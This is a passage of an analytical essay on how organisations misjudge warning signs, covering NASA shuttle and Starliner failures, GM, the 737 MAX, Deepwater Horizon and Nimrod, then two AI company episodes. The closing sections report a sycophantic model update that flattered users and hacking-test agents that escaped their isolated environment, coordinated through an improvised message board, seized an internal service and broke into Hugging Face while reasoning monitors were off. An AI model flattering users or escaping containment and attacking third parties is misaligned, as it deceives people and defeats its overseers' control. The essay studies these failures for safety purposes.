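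Vaughan accepted that production pressure mattered. She argued that tight budgets and crowded launch schedules had shaped what people at NASA regarded as normal engineering long before that night, so managers could follow ordinary procedure without feeling that they were trading safety for schedule. She also thought NASA's division into levels and specialisms kept people from seeing the whole problem, even when nobody was hiding anything. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in 2025. Rehberger argued that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

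The history of the joint fits her theory well. NASA and Thiokol accepted the damage in review after review for more than four years, and engineers helped write the justifications. Boisjoly told the commissioners that the chart he used to explain the danger that night also listed the reasons for continuing to fly. The managers don't seem to have been determined to launch whatever the risk. They had called off a launch the day before because of high crosswinds, and Hardy refused to overrule Thiokol.

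The half-hour break is harder for Vaughan to explain, because the stakes changed while the evidence stayed almost the same. Thiokol's managers knew little more about the seals at 11 pm than they had at 10:30 pm, but their customer had rejected their advice.

The comparison isn't perfect. Mulloy had presented arguments that Lund said he had not considered before, and Mason testified that the managers discussed tests in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. An honest engineer might have changed his mind for those reasons. But when the commissioners asked Lund why he had changed his, he said he had been unable to prove that the joint would fail, not that he had become convinced it would hold.

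Mason said the criticism from Marshall made little difference to him, and Mulloy doubted that anyone in Utah heard the remark about April. Mason may have been sincere, but the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also underestimated how much their role had influenced them.

Marshall's managers may have reversed the burden of proof partly out of habit. They were used to challenging whatever Thiokol recommended, which is good practice when a contractor wants to fly, because the contractor then has to defend the hardware. But when Thiokol recommended against launching, the same practice meant it had to defend the delay. Mulloy and Hardy may have thought they were being as rigorous as usual.

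Vaughan's account therefore better explains how burned seals became acceptable, and the Commission's why Thiokol changed its advice that night. The two explanations are also linked, because if NASA had not spent years accepting damage, the engineers would have had a clear rule to cite and the managers would have found it much harder to argue with them.

### Columbia's foam strikes

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after accepting a different kind of damage. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the original design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the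 flights for which NASA had usable images.

Over the years, people at NASA came to see foam damage as a repair job between flights instead of a threat to the crew. They called foam strikes "in family", a label meant for problems that NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood, even though NASA had never properly understood the strikes.

In October 2002, shortly before the Columbia accident, foam from the same area of the tank hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. NASA had classified earlier known losses from this area as in-flight anomalies, which required a formal resolution. This time managers asked for a study but did not classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly. The study's deadline slipped until after two more launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

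The Board linked this decision to a deadline for the International Space Station. NASA had committed to launching a station component called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Treating the foam as an anomaly could have delayed the flights that had to come before Node 2. But the deadline can explain only the last stage of NASA's growing acceptance of foam strikes, which began in the 1980s.

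During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, possibly from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the images. She couldn't find anyone who did, and the effort stopped. The engineers needed evidence of damage to show that the images were necessary, but they needed the images to get that evidence. The Board recognised that the burden of proof had been reversed, as it had been before Challenger, so that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

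The engineers also had a computer model, Crater, which predicted that the foam could have penetrated the full depth of the wing's protective tiles. They discounted the prediction because the model tended to exaggerate damage. They had reason to doubt it, but the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces researchers had used to check Crater, so the model's past exaggeration was a poor reason for confidence.

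### Starliner's delayed classification

NASA introduced reforms after Columbia, but investigators of the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, in June 2024, found some of the same problems. Starliner is a capsule for carrying astronauts to the space station under a programme in which NASA buys flights from private companies. On that flight, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. For a time it could not move forward and had only limited control over which way it pointed. Four of the thrusters started working again and the capsule docked.

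NASA had planned for the mission to last eight to 14 days (NASA, 2026). Instead, it brought the capsule back empty in September, and the two astronauts returned in March 2025 on a Dragon capsule built by SpaceX, the programme's other supplier.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that its thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. Thrusters then failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022. According to Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, earlier investigations had often stopped before they found the cause, or had accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight. Its investigators concluded that, in doing so, NASA had mischaracterised how serious the overheating was, because nobody had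 solved it.

According to that finding, the people who accepted the risk relied on a wrong description of it. The same was true of the O-ring risk, at least for the senior officials who had never heard of the waivers.

The investigators interviewed 66 people about the organisation of the flight. Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it would still have one if the other had to stop flying. The investigators found that this goal had led the programme to accept more risk, and Isaacman said in NASA's statement that it had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission.

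Schedule pressure lasted for years. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. A team that is nearly always about to launch may never feel that it has time for a long investigation. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of a June 2026 audit by NASA's inspector general, adds a different explanation. The auditors concluded that NASA had accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules because it was overconfident in an experienced company. Such overconfidence can be an honest error and can still lead to the same decisions as schedule pressure.

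While the capsule was docked, NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should return in it. Some interviewees felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing the opposing case to pushing a rock uphill. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* describes a similar concern among NASA's independent safety advisers. They saw an important difference between trying to prove Starliner safe for the return and treating it as unfit while making another spacecraft the main plan. The investigation could reach the same answer either way, but under the first approach Starliner is the default if time runs out.

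NASA did not initially classify the crewed flight as a mishap or even as a "high visibility close call", its term for a serious near miss. It had publicly given the uncrewed 2019 flight that second label. Without either label, the programme was at first allowed to investigate itself, and NASA did not appoint an independent team until February 2025, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew should return.

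In February 2026, NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. Any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage falls into this category, even if no one dies. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports Isaacman's statement that the cost was 100 times this threshold, or about $200 million.

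NASA OIG found that the reclassification took 21 months. The delay may have had innocent causes. NASA OIG also found that the reporting rules were ambiguous, and the full cost may not have been clear in the first weeks. The capsule had docked without hurting anyone, and the near-miss experiments suggest that people tend to judge such an outcome as a success. But uncertainty about the exact cost would not explain why a mishap costing about $200 million, far above the $2 million threshold, stayed out of the category for so long. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation had played a part.

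Isaacman was criticising decisions made under his predecessor, and he had flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule, so his account needs some independent support. The investigators' report provides some, because they finished it in November 2025, before he took office. But their evidence about pressure still comes largely from what people remembered and felt. Interviews can show that staff thought managers were lobbying for Starliner, but not what the result of a particular risk assessment would have been if NASA had not wanted a second supplier.

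NASA resisted the pressure on its most important decision and sent Starliner home without the astronauts. The investigators found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout the mission. During the return, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving one working thruster for that direction of control. If that one had also failed with people on board, they would have died.

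## Cars, aircraft and oil wells: how hazards were classified too low

In other industries, as with Starliner, how a problem is classified affects who examines it next and whether cost can be a reason not to fix it. Inquiries into four other failures found that people had classified an ambiguous finding as less serious than it was, or had not finished classifying it.

| Case | Ambiguous finding | Label people used | More serious label |
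|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors ignition switch | Cars stalled when a knee bumped the key | Customer convenience | Safety defect |
| Boeing 737 MAX | New software could push the plane's nose down by mistake | Addition to an existing system | New, safety-critical function |
| Deepwater Horizon oil rig | Two pressure readings that should have matched did not | Test passed | Test failed |
| RAF Nimrod | A hot pipe might ignite leaking fuel | Unclassified, later "tolerable" | Intolerable fire risk |

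### Stalling as an inconvenience

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the driver's knee bumped the key, the engine could stall while the car was moving. The driver would then lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that a Cobalt stalled this way on GM's test track as early as 2004. GM didn't recall the cars until 2014, when it linked the switches to at least 13 deaths.

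A driver can usually still steer and brake a stalled car with some effort, so a stall isn't always dangerous. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but treated them as a customer convenience issue. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the phrase "something annoying but not particularly problematic." GM didn't change this classification when outsiders raised the problem. In June 2005, according to Insurance Journal (2014), reporters who had test-driven Cobalts asked GM about engines that stalled when their knees hit the ignition switch.

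If GM had classified the stalls as a safety defect, it would have had to recall the cars whatever the cost. Under the milder label, a repair had to be worth its price, and in 2005 GM closed a review of the switch without fixing it because the proposed repairs were too slow and too expensive. Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's inquiry, argued in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that cost would have been irrelevant if staff had classified the problem correctly. The milder label therefore let staff reject repairs over cost without having to weigh money against lives.

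The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports that the inquiry blamed engineering ignorance and slow bureaucracy, and did not find a deliberate cover-up. The engineers did not realise that a stall caused by the key also disabled the airbags. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that one engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification, and that the people investigating the Cobalt didn't know this until 2013. The same engineer later approved a different switch for newer cars. Investigators struggled to explain why the newer cars didn't stall, because they never compared the two switches.

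GM had already accepted that stalling alone could be a safety defect, so ignorance about the airbags doesn't fully explain the label. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out that GM had recalled some 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because an electrical fault could make them stall. GM's recall notice warned that this could cause a crash. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that GM had lost a court case over whether losing power on the road was a safety defect.

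The two recalls come close to the comparison suggested earlier, in which one company judges two similar results differently. But they also differ in ways unrelated to cost. The Bravada and Envoy might not restart after stalling, and the regulator had been investigating them since January 2003. The comparison shows that GM could have called the Cobalt's stalls a safety defect, but it doesn't show that cost was the reason GM didn't. GM may have been stricter when a regulator was pressing it.

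### The price of calling software new

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus plane. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The fullest account of how Boeing classified MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

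In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Boeing observed that pilots typically responded in about four seconds, as federal guidance assumed. How serious the fault was therefore depended on whether Boeing planned for a typical pilot or a slow one. At least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 included the ten-second result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

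In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to call the software MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. The minutes recorded a concern that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". According to an entry in a company database, every new buzzword cost Boeing and the airlines money because they had to change manuals and training. A Boeing employee authorised to check the plane's compliance on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

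In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that required Boeing to cut the price of each 737 MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the discount could have come to between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing and the FAA did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. Then in March 2016 Boeing redesigned the software to work at lower speeds and to move the plane's horizontal stabiliser, part of its tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the change. After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot who kept fighting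 the software could end up with the plane badly out of balance.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, who checked compliance for the FAA. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, about 31% had experienced it more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed their judgements, and representatives who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

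The committee concluded that pressure over costs and schedules had undermined the MAX's safety. It also found a lot of ignorance about MCAS. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the system's redesign without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond to it. In another 2016 email, a Boeing employee wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty.

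The 2013 minutes are strong evidence that cost affected how Boeing described the MCAS software, but they don't show that anyone at the meeting thought it was dangerous. No senior executives attended, the description was technically accurate, and Boeing did tell the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new. The committee found it hard to tell whether Boeing had later kept MCAS out of the pilots' manuals to deceive them or through poor judgement.

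### Explaining away a pressure reading

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were finishing an exploratory well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Before leaving, they had to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. They did this with a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. The pressure then stays low if the cement holds, but rises again if oil or gas leaks in.

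The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it kept rising and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch, while the pressure in the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the seabed, was zero. The two readings should have been the same, according to congressional material quoted in Emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). The crew watched the kill line for half an hour, saw no flow, and declared that the well had passed the test. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died.

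A crew member had explained the high reading as a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed on the fluid below. Experts consulted by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill said this could not have caused the reading. According to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, the commission's chief counsel called such explanations "facially implausible". When a BP manager from the rig repeated the theory less than a week after the blowout, a BP vice president replied with a string of question marks.

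The crew found an explanation for the alarming reading but don't seem to have looked for an explanation of the reassuring one. A blocked pipe or closed valve could have kept the pressure in the kill line at zero even with the well leaking. The two readings contradicted each other and either could have been wrong, so this looks like asymmetric scrutiny.

If the crew had declared the test a failure, they would have had to find the leak and perhaps repair the cement. The well was already about six weeks behind schedule, and the rig cost BP roughly $1 million a day. The National Commission found that many of the companies' risky decisions had saved time and money, but it did not show that the crew declared the test a success for that reason. They were standing above the well, so they probably would not have gone ahead if they believed the test had failed, but they could have believed a bad explanation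 because they wanted to finish.

Poor training and management also made the mistake easier to make. Neither the regulator nor the companies had a standard procedure for interpreting the test. A clear rule that the readings must match would have made it harder for the crew to explain the difference away. BP also did not require its staff on the rig to call experts on shore about a confusing result. The National Commission traced the disaster to management failures at BP, its cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner Transocean (Moritis, 2011, *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*).

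### Signing off the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the British government, concluded in his 2009 review that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct. BAE Systems, the plane's manufacturer, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

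The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger. BAE Systems drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was both open and unclassified.

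It is honest to label a hazard "unclassified" when nobody has properly assessed it, provided everyone can see that the work isn't finished. But at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the work was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unclassified. The project team signed off the work without checking it properly, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

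Assessing the remaining hazards would have taken more time and money. If engineers had judged the fire risk intolerable, the RAF might have had to modify or ground planes it was using in military operations. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists pressure to save money among the organisational causes Haddon-Cave identified. He also criticised BAE Systems for rushing the work and cutting corners.

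Haddon-Cave also found that people had become complacent. Because the Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, they assumed it was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork. People who believe this can rush a safety case without feeling that they are taking a risk. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been treated as a warning. BAE Systems accepted that it had not properly followed its own procedures and apologised (BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009)).

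### When ignorance follows from a label

The Boeing case provides the clearest evidence that pressure influenced a hazard classification, because employees recorded cost as a reason while they were choosing it. BAE Systems' concealment was more serious, but its wish to finish the work more clearly affected what it told its customer than how it assessed any particular hazard. At GM, cost influenced what people did after they had classified the stalls as an inconvenience, but it may not have influenced the classification itself. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had reasons to want the test to pass, but there is no direct evidence that those reasons affected their judgement.

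Ignorance and pressure can also combine. The FAA knew too little about MCAS partly because Boeing had described it in a way that attracted little attention. QinetiQ and the project team relied on a false impression that the Nimrod work was complete. At GM, the label may have kept people ignorant even if nobody chose it for commercial reasons, because engineers have less reason to study crashes when they think the problem is an inconvenience.

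An inquiry can therefore be right that most of the people involved didn't understand the danger, even if commercial pressure helps to explain why. An AI company's safety committee could fail to understand a danger in the same way if a responder filed an alarm as a configuration fault because a launch was close.

### Knowing how the story ends

Accident investigators know what happened next, which can make the danger seem more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this effect, hindsight bias, in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first, people read accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were not told the outcome, and the others were each told that one of the four had really happened.

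People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. In the second experiment, people who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they didn't, but still overestimated what they would have known. In the third, they overestimated what other people had known. Most were unaware that the outcome had influenced them.

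FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication of these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 participants, but Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original was hard to replicate. Hindsight bias is a good reason to be cautious about accident inquiries, but these studies don't show how much it distorted any particular one.

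Hindsight probably affects some findings more than others. The Boeing engineer who wrote "I don't think this is safety" looks careless now because his colleague's question described what later happened on both planes. Without the crashes, he might seem like a reasonable engineer answering one of many questions about a test flight. Recognizing the mistake on the Deepwater Horizon depends less on hindsight, because anyone who understood how the pipes were connected could have said beforehand that the readings should match.

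Investigators can also have a stake in what they find. Valukas chaired GM's outside law firm, and GM's chief executive and board hired him. A finding of ignorance was better for GM than a finding that it had knowingly traded lives for money, and forensic experts can lean towards whoever retains them even when they try to be impartial. But Valukas's evidence included more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. The 737 MAX and Nimrod investigators may have had more reason to find fault, because Democratic staff wrote the 737 MAX report and the Nimrod review's terms of reference required Haddon-Cave to assess who was responsible.

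### Pressure that didn't end in an accident

Even an unbiased investigator would usually lack a comparison group, because governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that went well. Suppose 1,000 projects each produce a disputed finding, and staff always give it the milder label. Ten of the projects later have accidents, and investigators find strong commercial pressure in eight of them. Whether this is good evidence that pressure causes accidents depends on how common pressure was in the projects that nobody investigated. The table shows two possibilities.

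| | Projects under strong pressure | Accidents among them | Other projects | Accidents among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure makes no difference | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Pressure quadruples the risk | 500 | 8 (1.6%) | 500 | 2 (0.4%) |

Someone who read only about the ten accidents could not tell these possibilities apart. In Boeing's survey, nearly two-fifths of its representatives reported feeling undue pressure, so pressure was probably also present during a lot of work that never contributed to a crash.

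In the example, 990 projects used the milder label without an accident. Many of those labels may have been correct, while others may have been wrong on projects that were lucky. An inquiry into one accident usually can't determine how many were wrong. GM must have received many complaints about problems that were only inconvenient, and a rule that would have caught the Cobalt's switch might also have flagged thousands of harmless faults.

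Warnings are also easier to find after an accident. The committee that investigated Boeing received about 600,000 pages of records. If one page in 10,000 contained a worried remark about something that turned out to be harmless, the investigators would have 60 such remarks to choose from. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early research, Fischhoff credits a book on the attack on Pearl Harbor that described how the navy's commander was blamed for missing signals buried in noise.

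In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the Boeing 737 MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were putting safety at risk. He recommended pausing production, but Boeing kept increasing it. The first of two MAX crashes happened less than five months later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he had identified contributed to either crash. His warning is evidence of pressure in the factory, but the crashes don't show that he was right about its effects.

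### What documents from before an accident can show

Inquiries are most useful when they find evidence that would mean the same thing if nothing had gone wrong, because then we don't have to guess how obvious the danger was. The minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting would show that cost influenced the description of MCAS even if no MAX had crashed. Similarly, a hazard log that listed a fire risk as "Unclassified" after a company had presented the work as complete would show that the work was unfinished, even if there had been no fire.

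Interviews after an accident are weaker evidence of motive than documents written at the time, because people may want to protect themselves or may misremember what they thought. But people rarely write down that they are calling something harmless because they want to launch, and those whose reasoning is biased may not know it. A record that never mentions cost is therefore weak evidence that cost had no influence.

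Investigators can also look for similar decisions that caused no trouble. Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military refuelling plane. That version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls. This shows that Boeing knew how to build a safer version, but it doesn't explain why Boeing chose differently for the MAX, a different plane with different customers.

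Investigators could check this more directly by giving engineers the records as they stood before the accident, without saying what happened. They would mix in records of similar features that had caused no problems and ask which features needed action. If most engineers picked out the feature that later failed, the danger was probably visible at the time. If they flagged the harmless features just as often, the warning looks clear only in hindsight. This test would be difficult to run for the 737 MAX now, because most aviation engineers would recognise the file.

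## Warning signs recorded by AI companies and how staff judged them

OpenAI has published accounts of two episodes in which its staff saw a warning sign and carried on. The company wrote both accounts after things had gone wrong and chose what to include, so they are weaker evidence than the minutes and emails that investigators obtained from Boeing. But they record who noticed what and when, which outsiders can rarely find out about an AI company. OpenAI has also stopped work several times since July 2026 because of a warning, so we can compare its decisions to stop with its decisions to carry on.

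### Good numbers and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had four main kinds of check. Automated tests measured the model's personality and skills such as maths and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing how people rated and used the two versions.

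OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

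The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that there were problems with the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Four days later it said publicly that launching the model had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI went with the numbers partly because the testers had to justify a delay and had only a feeling to go on. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone having to show that the numbers, which looked good, could have revealed a problem like the one the testers sensed.

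OpenAI's pre-launch tests could not have revealed the model's sycophancy. None of them measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. The A/B test was worse than no test, because it measured whether users were pleased, which tends to favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI also suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped cause the sycophancy. If so, the A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of user approval that had helped make it sycophantic.

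Good results with users can be misleading, as some invented figures show. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 15% of the good ones. If testers say they are uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a problem rises from 10% to 31%. Suppose also that 70% of good updates do well with users. If only 20% of bad updates do, a good result lowers the chance of a problem from 31% to 11%. But if the usual problem is flattery, perhaps 80% of bad updates do well with users, and a good result raises the chance slightly, to 34%. Someone who wrongly assumes that bad updates rarely do well with users will feel reassured when they should be a little more worried.

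The missing test explains why the numbers looked good, but only partly explains why OpenAI trusted them over its testers. OpenAI used vibe checks because they might catch problems that the automated and A/B tests missed, so clean results on those tests were a poor reason to overrule the testers.

The decision may still have been reasonable at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, and it didn't state in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If testers raised vague doubts about every update, and the earlier ones had caused no trouble, these doubts would have been weak evidence. OpenAI also expected the change to be fairly subtle, so perhaps nobody thought much was at stake.

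The account doesn't mention commercial motives, deadlines, rivals or revenue, and it doesn't name the people who made the decision. Pressure could have influenced them, but the events it describes can be explained without it. Commercial interests may have had an effect much earlier, when OpenAI decided what to measure. A company has more business reasons to track whether people like its product and how much they use it than to measure whether the product agrees with them too readily. Safety reviewers could therefore have plenty of reassuring numbers even if none of them were thinking about money.

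Before this episode, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Afterwards it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for volunteers. The new policy allows testers' concerns to stop a launch, but someone must still decide when those concerns are strong enough to do so.

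### The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

The second episode took place over several weeks and involved several groups of staff. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

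The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a blog post OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and had seen forbidden internet access | The two accounts give no decision |
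| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | While investigating an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and cut off the agents' access |
| 7 July | Engineers had rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
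| 19 July | A new alert led responders to the same kind of hacking test | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The people handling the matter were therefore probably not hiding what they knew.

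OpenAI says that when the leaders in charge of incident response dealt with the 5 July incident, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the leaders had never heard about the board or had read a brief mention of it and missed why it mattered.

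Who made the mistake depends on whether the leaders received the information. If nobody passed it on, the reporting failed, and the leaders made an honest and perhaps good judgement from what they had. If they did receive it, they could have asked whether agents that had organised themselves once would do so again. Either way, they restarted the tests without understanding the part of the problem that their repairs didn't address. The NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch also didn't know the history of the seals.

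No outside account settles the question either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the same sequence of warnings, but it relies on OpenAI's report, so it doesn't independently confirm it. OpenAI also had METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine the incident, but OpenAI says their task was to assess the behaviour of the models, not that of its staff.

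### Why on-call staff might have let the test run

Of these decisions, the advice on 27 June is the closest to a safety-significance judgement, and OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for it. The most innocent explanation is that staff handled the alert as an ordinary security matter. Responders to such an alert first want to know whether an intruder is in the network. Here the source was the company's own hacking test, and a model told to hack will do suspicious things, so someone on call could reasonably have felt that the alert was explained.

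But finding the source of the activity doesn't show that the activity was harmless. The responders also knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, which was not part of the test. Unlike the Deepwater Horizon crew, who accepted a false explanation for an alarming reading, OpenAI's responders had a true one. People may be even more inclined to stop investigating when their explanation is correct.

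Unclear responsibilities could also have contributed. OpenAI's technical report says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. The company has promised to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June. A security responder who thought a test had merely gone wrong may not have known that the alignment team, which works on making models act as intended, would have found the behaviour alarming.

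OpenAI also had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which might have helped the staff, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitors it had in June might not have raised the alert as early.

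Cost might explain why the monitors weren't running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. However, the company says it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not put these tests in that group. Both explanations can be true, because a company only has to rank its risks if it can't or won't pay to monitor everything.

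The evidence for schedule pressure is weaker. The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so stopping its tests could not have delayed its launch. However, the company was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from its main product line, and researchers may feel pressed for time even without a launch date. The restart two days after the 5 July incident could mean that people were in a hurry, but it could equally mean that they had fixed every problem they knew about and saw no reason to wait.

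The message board may also have begun to seem normal, because staff had noticed it in May and again in June and no disaster had followed. That would be an early stage of what Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance. But we know of only two sightings, possibly by people who never spoke to each other, whereas NASA and Thiokol formally accepted damaged seals repeatedly for years.

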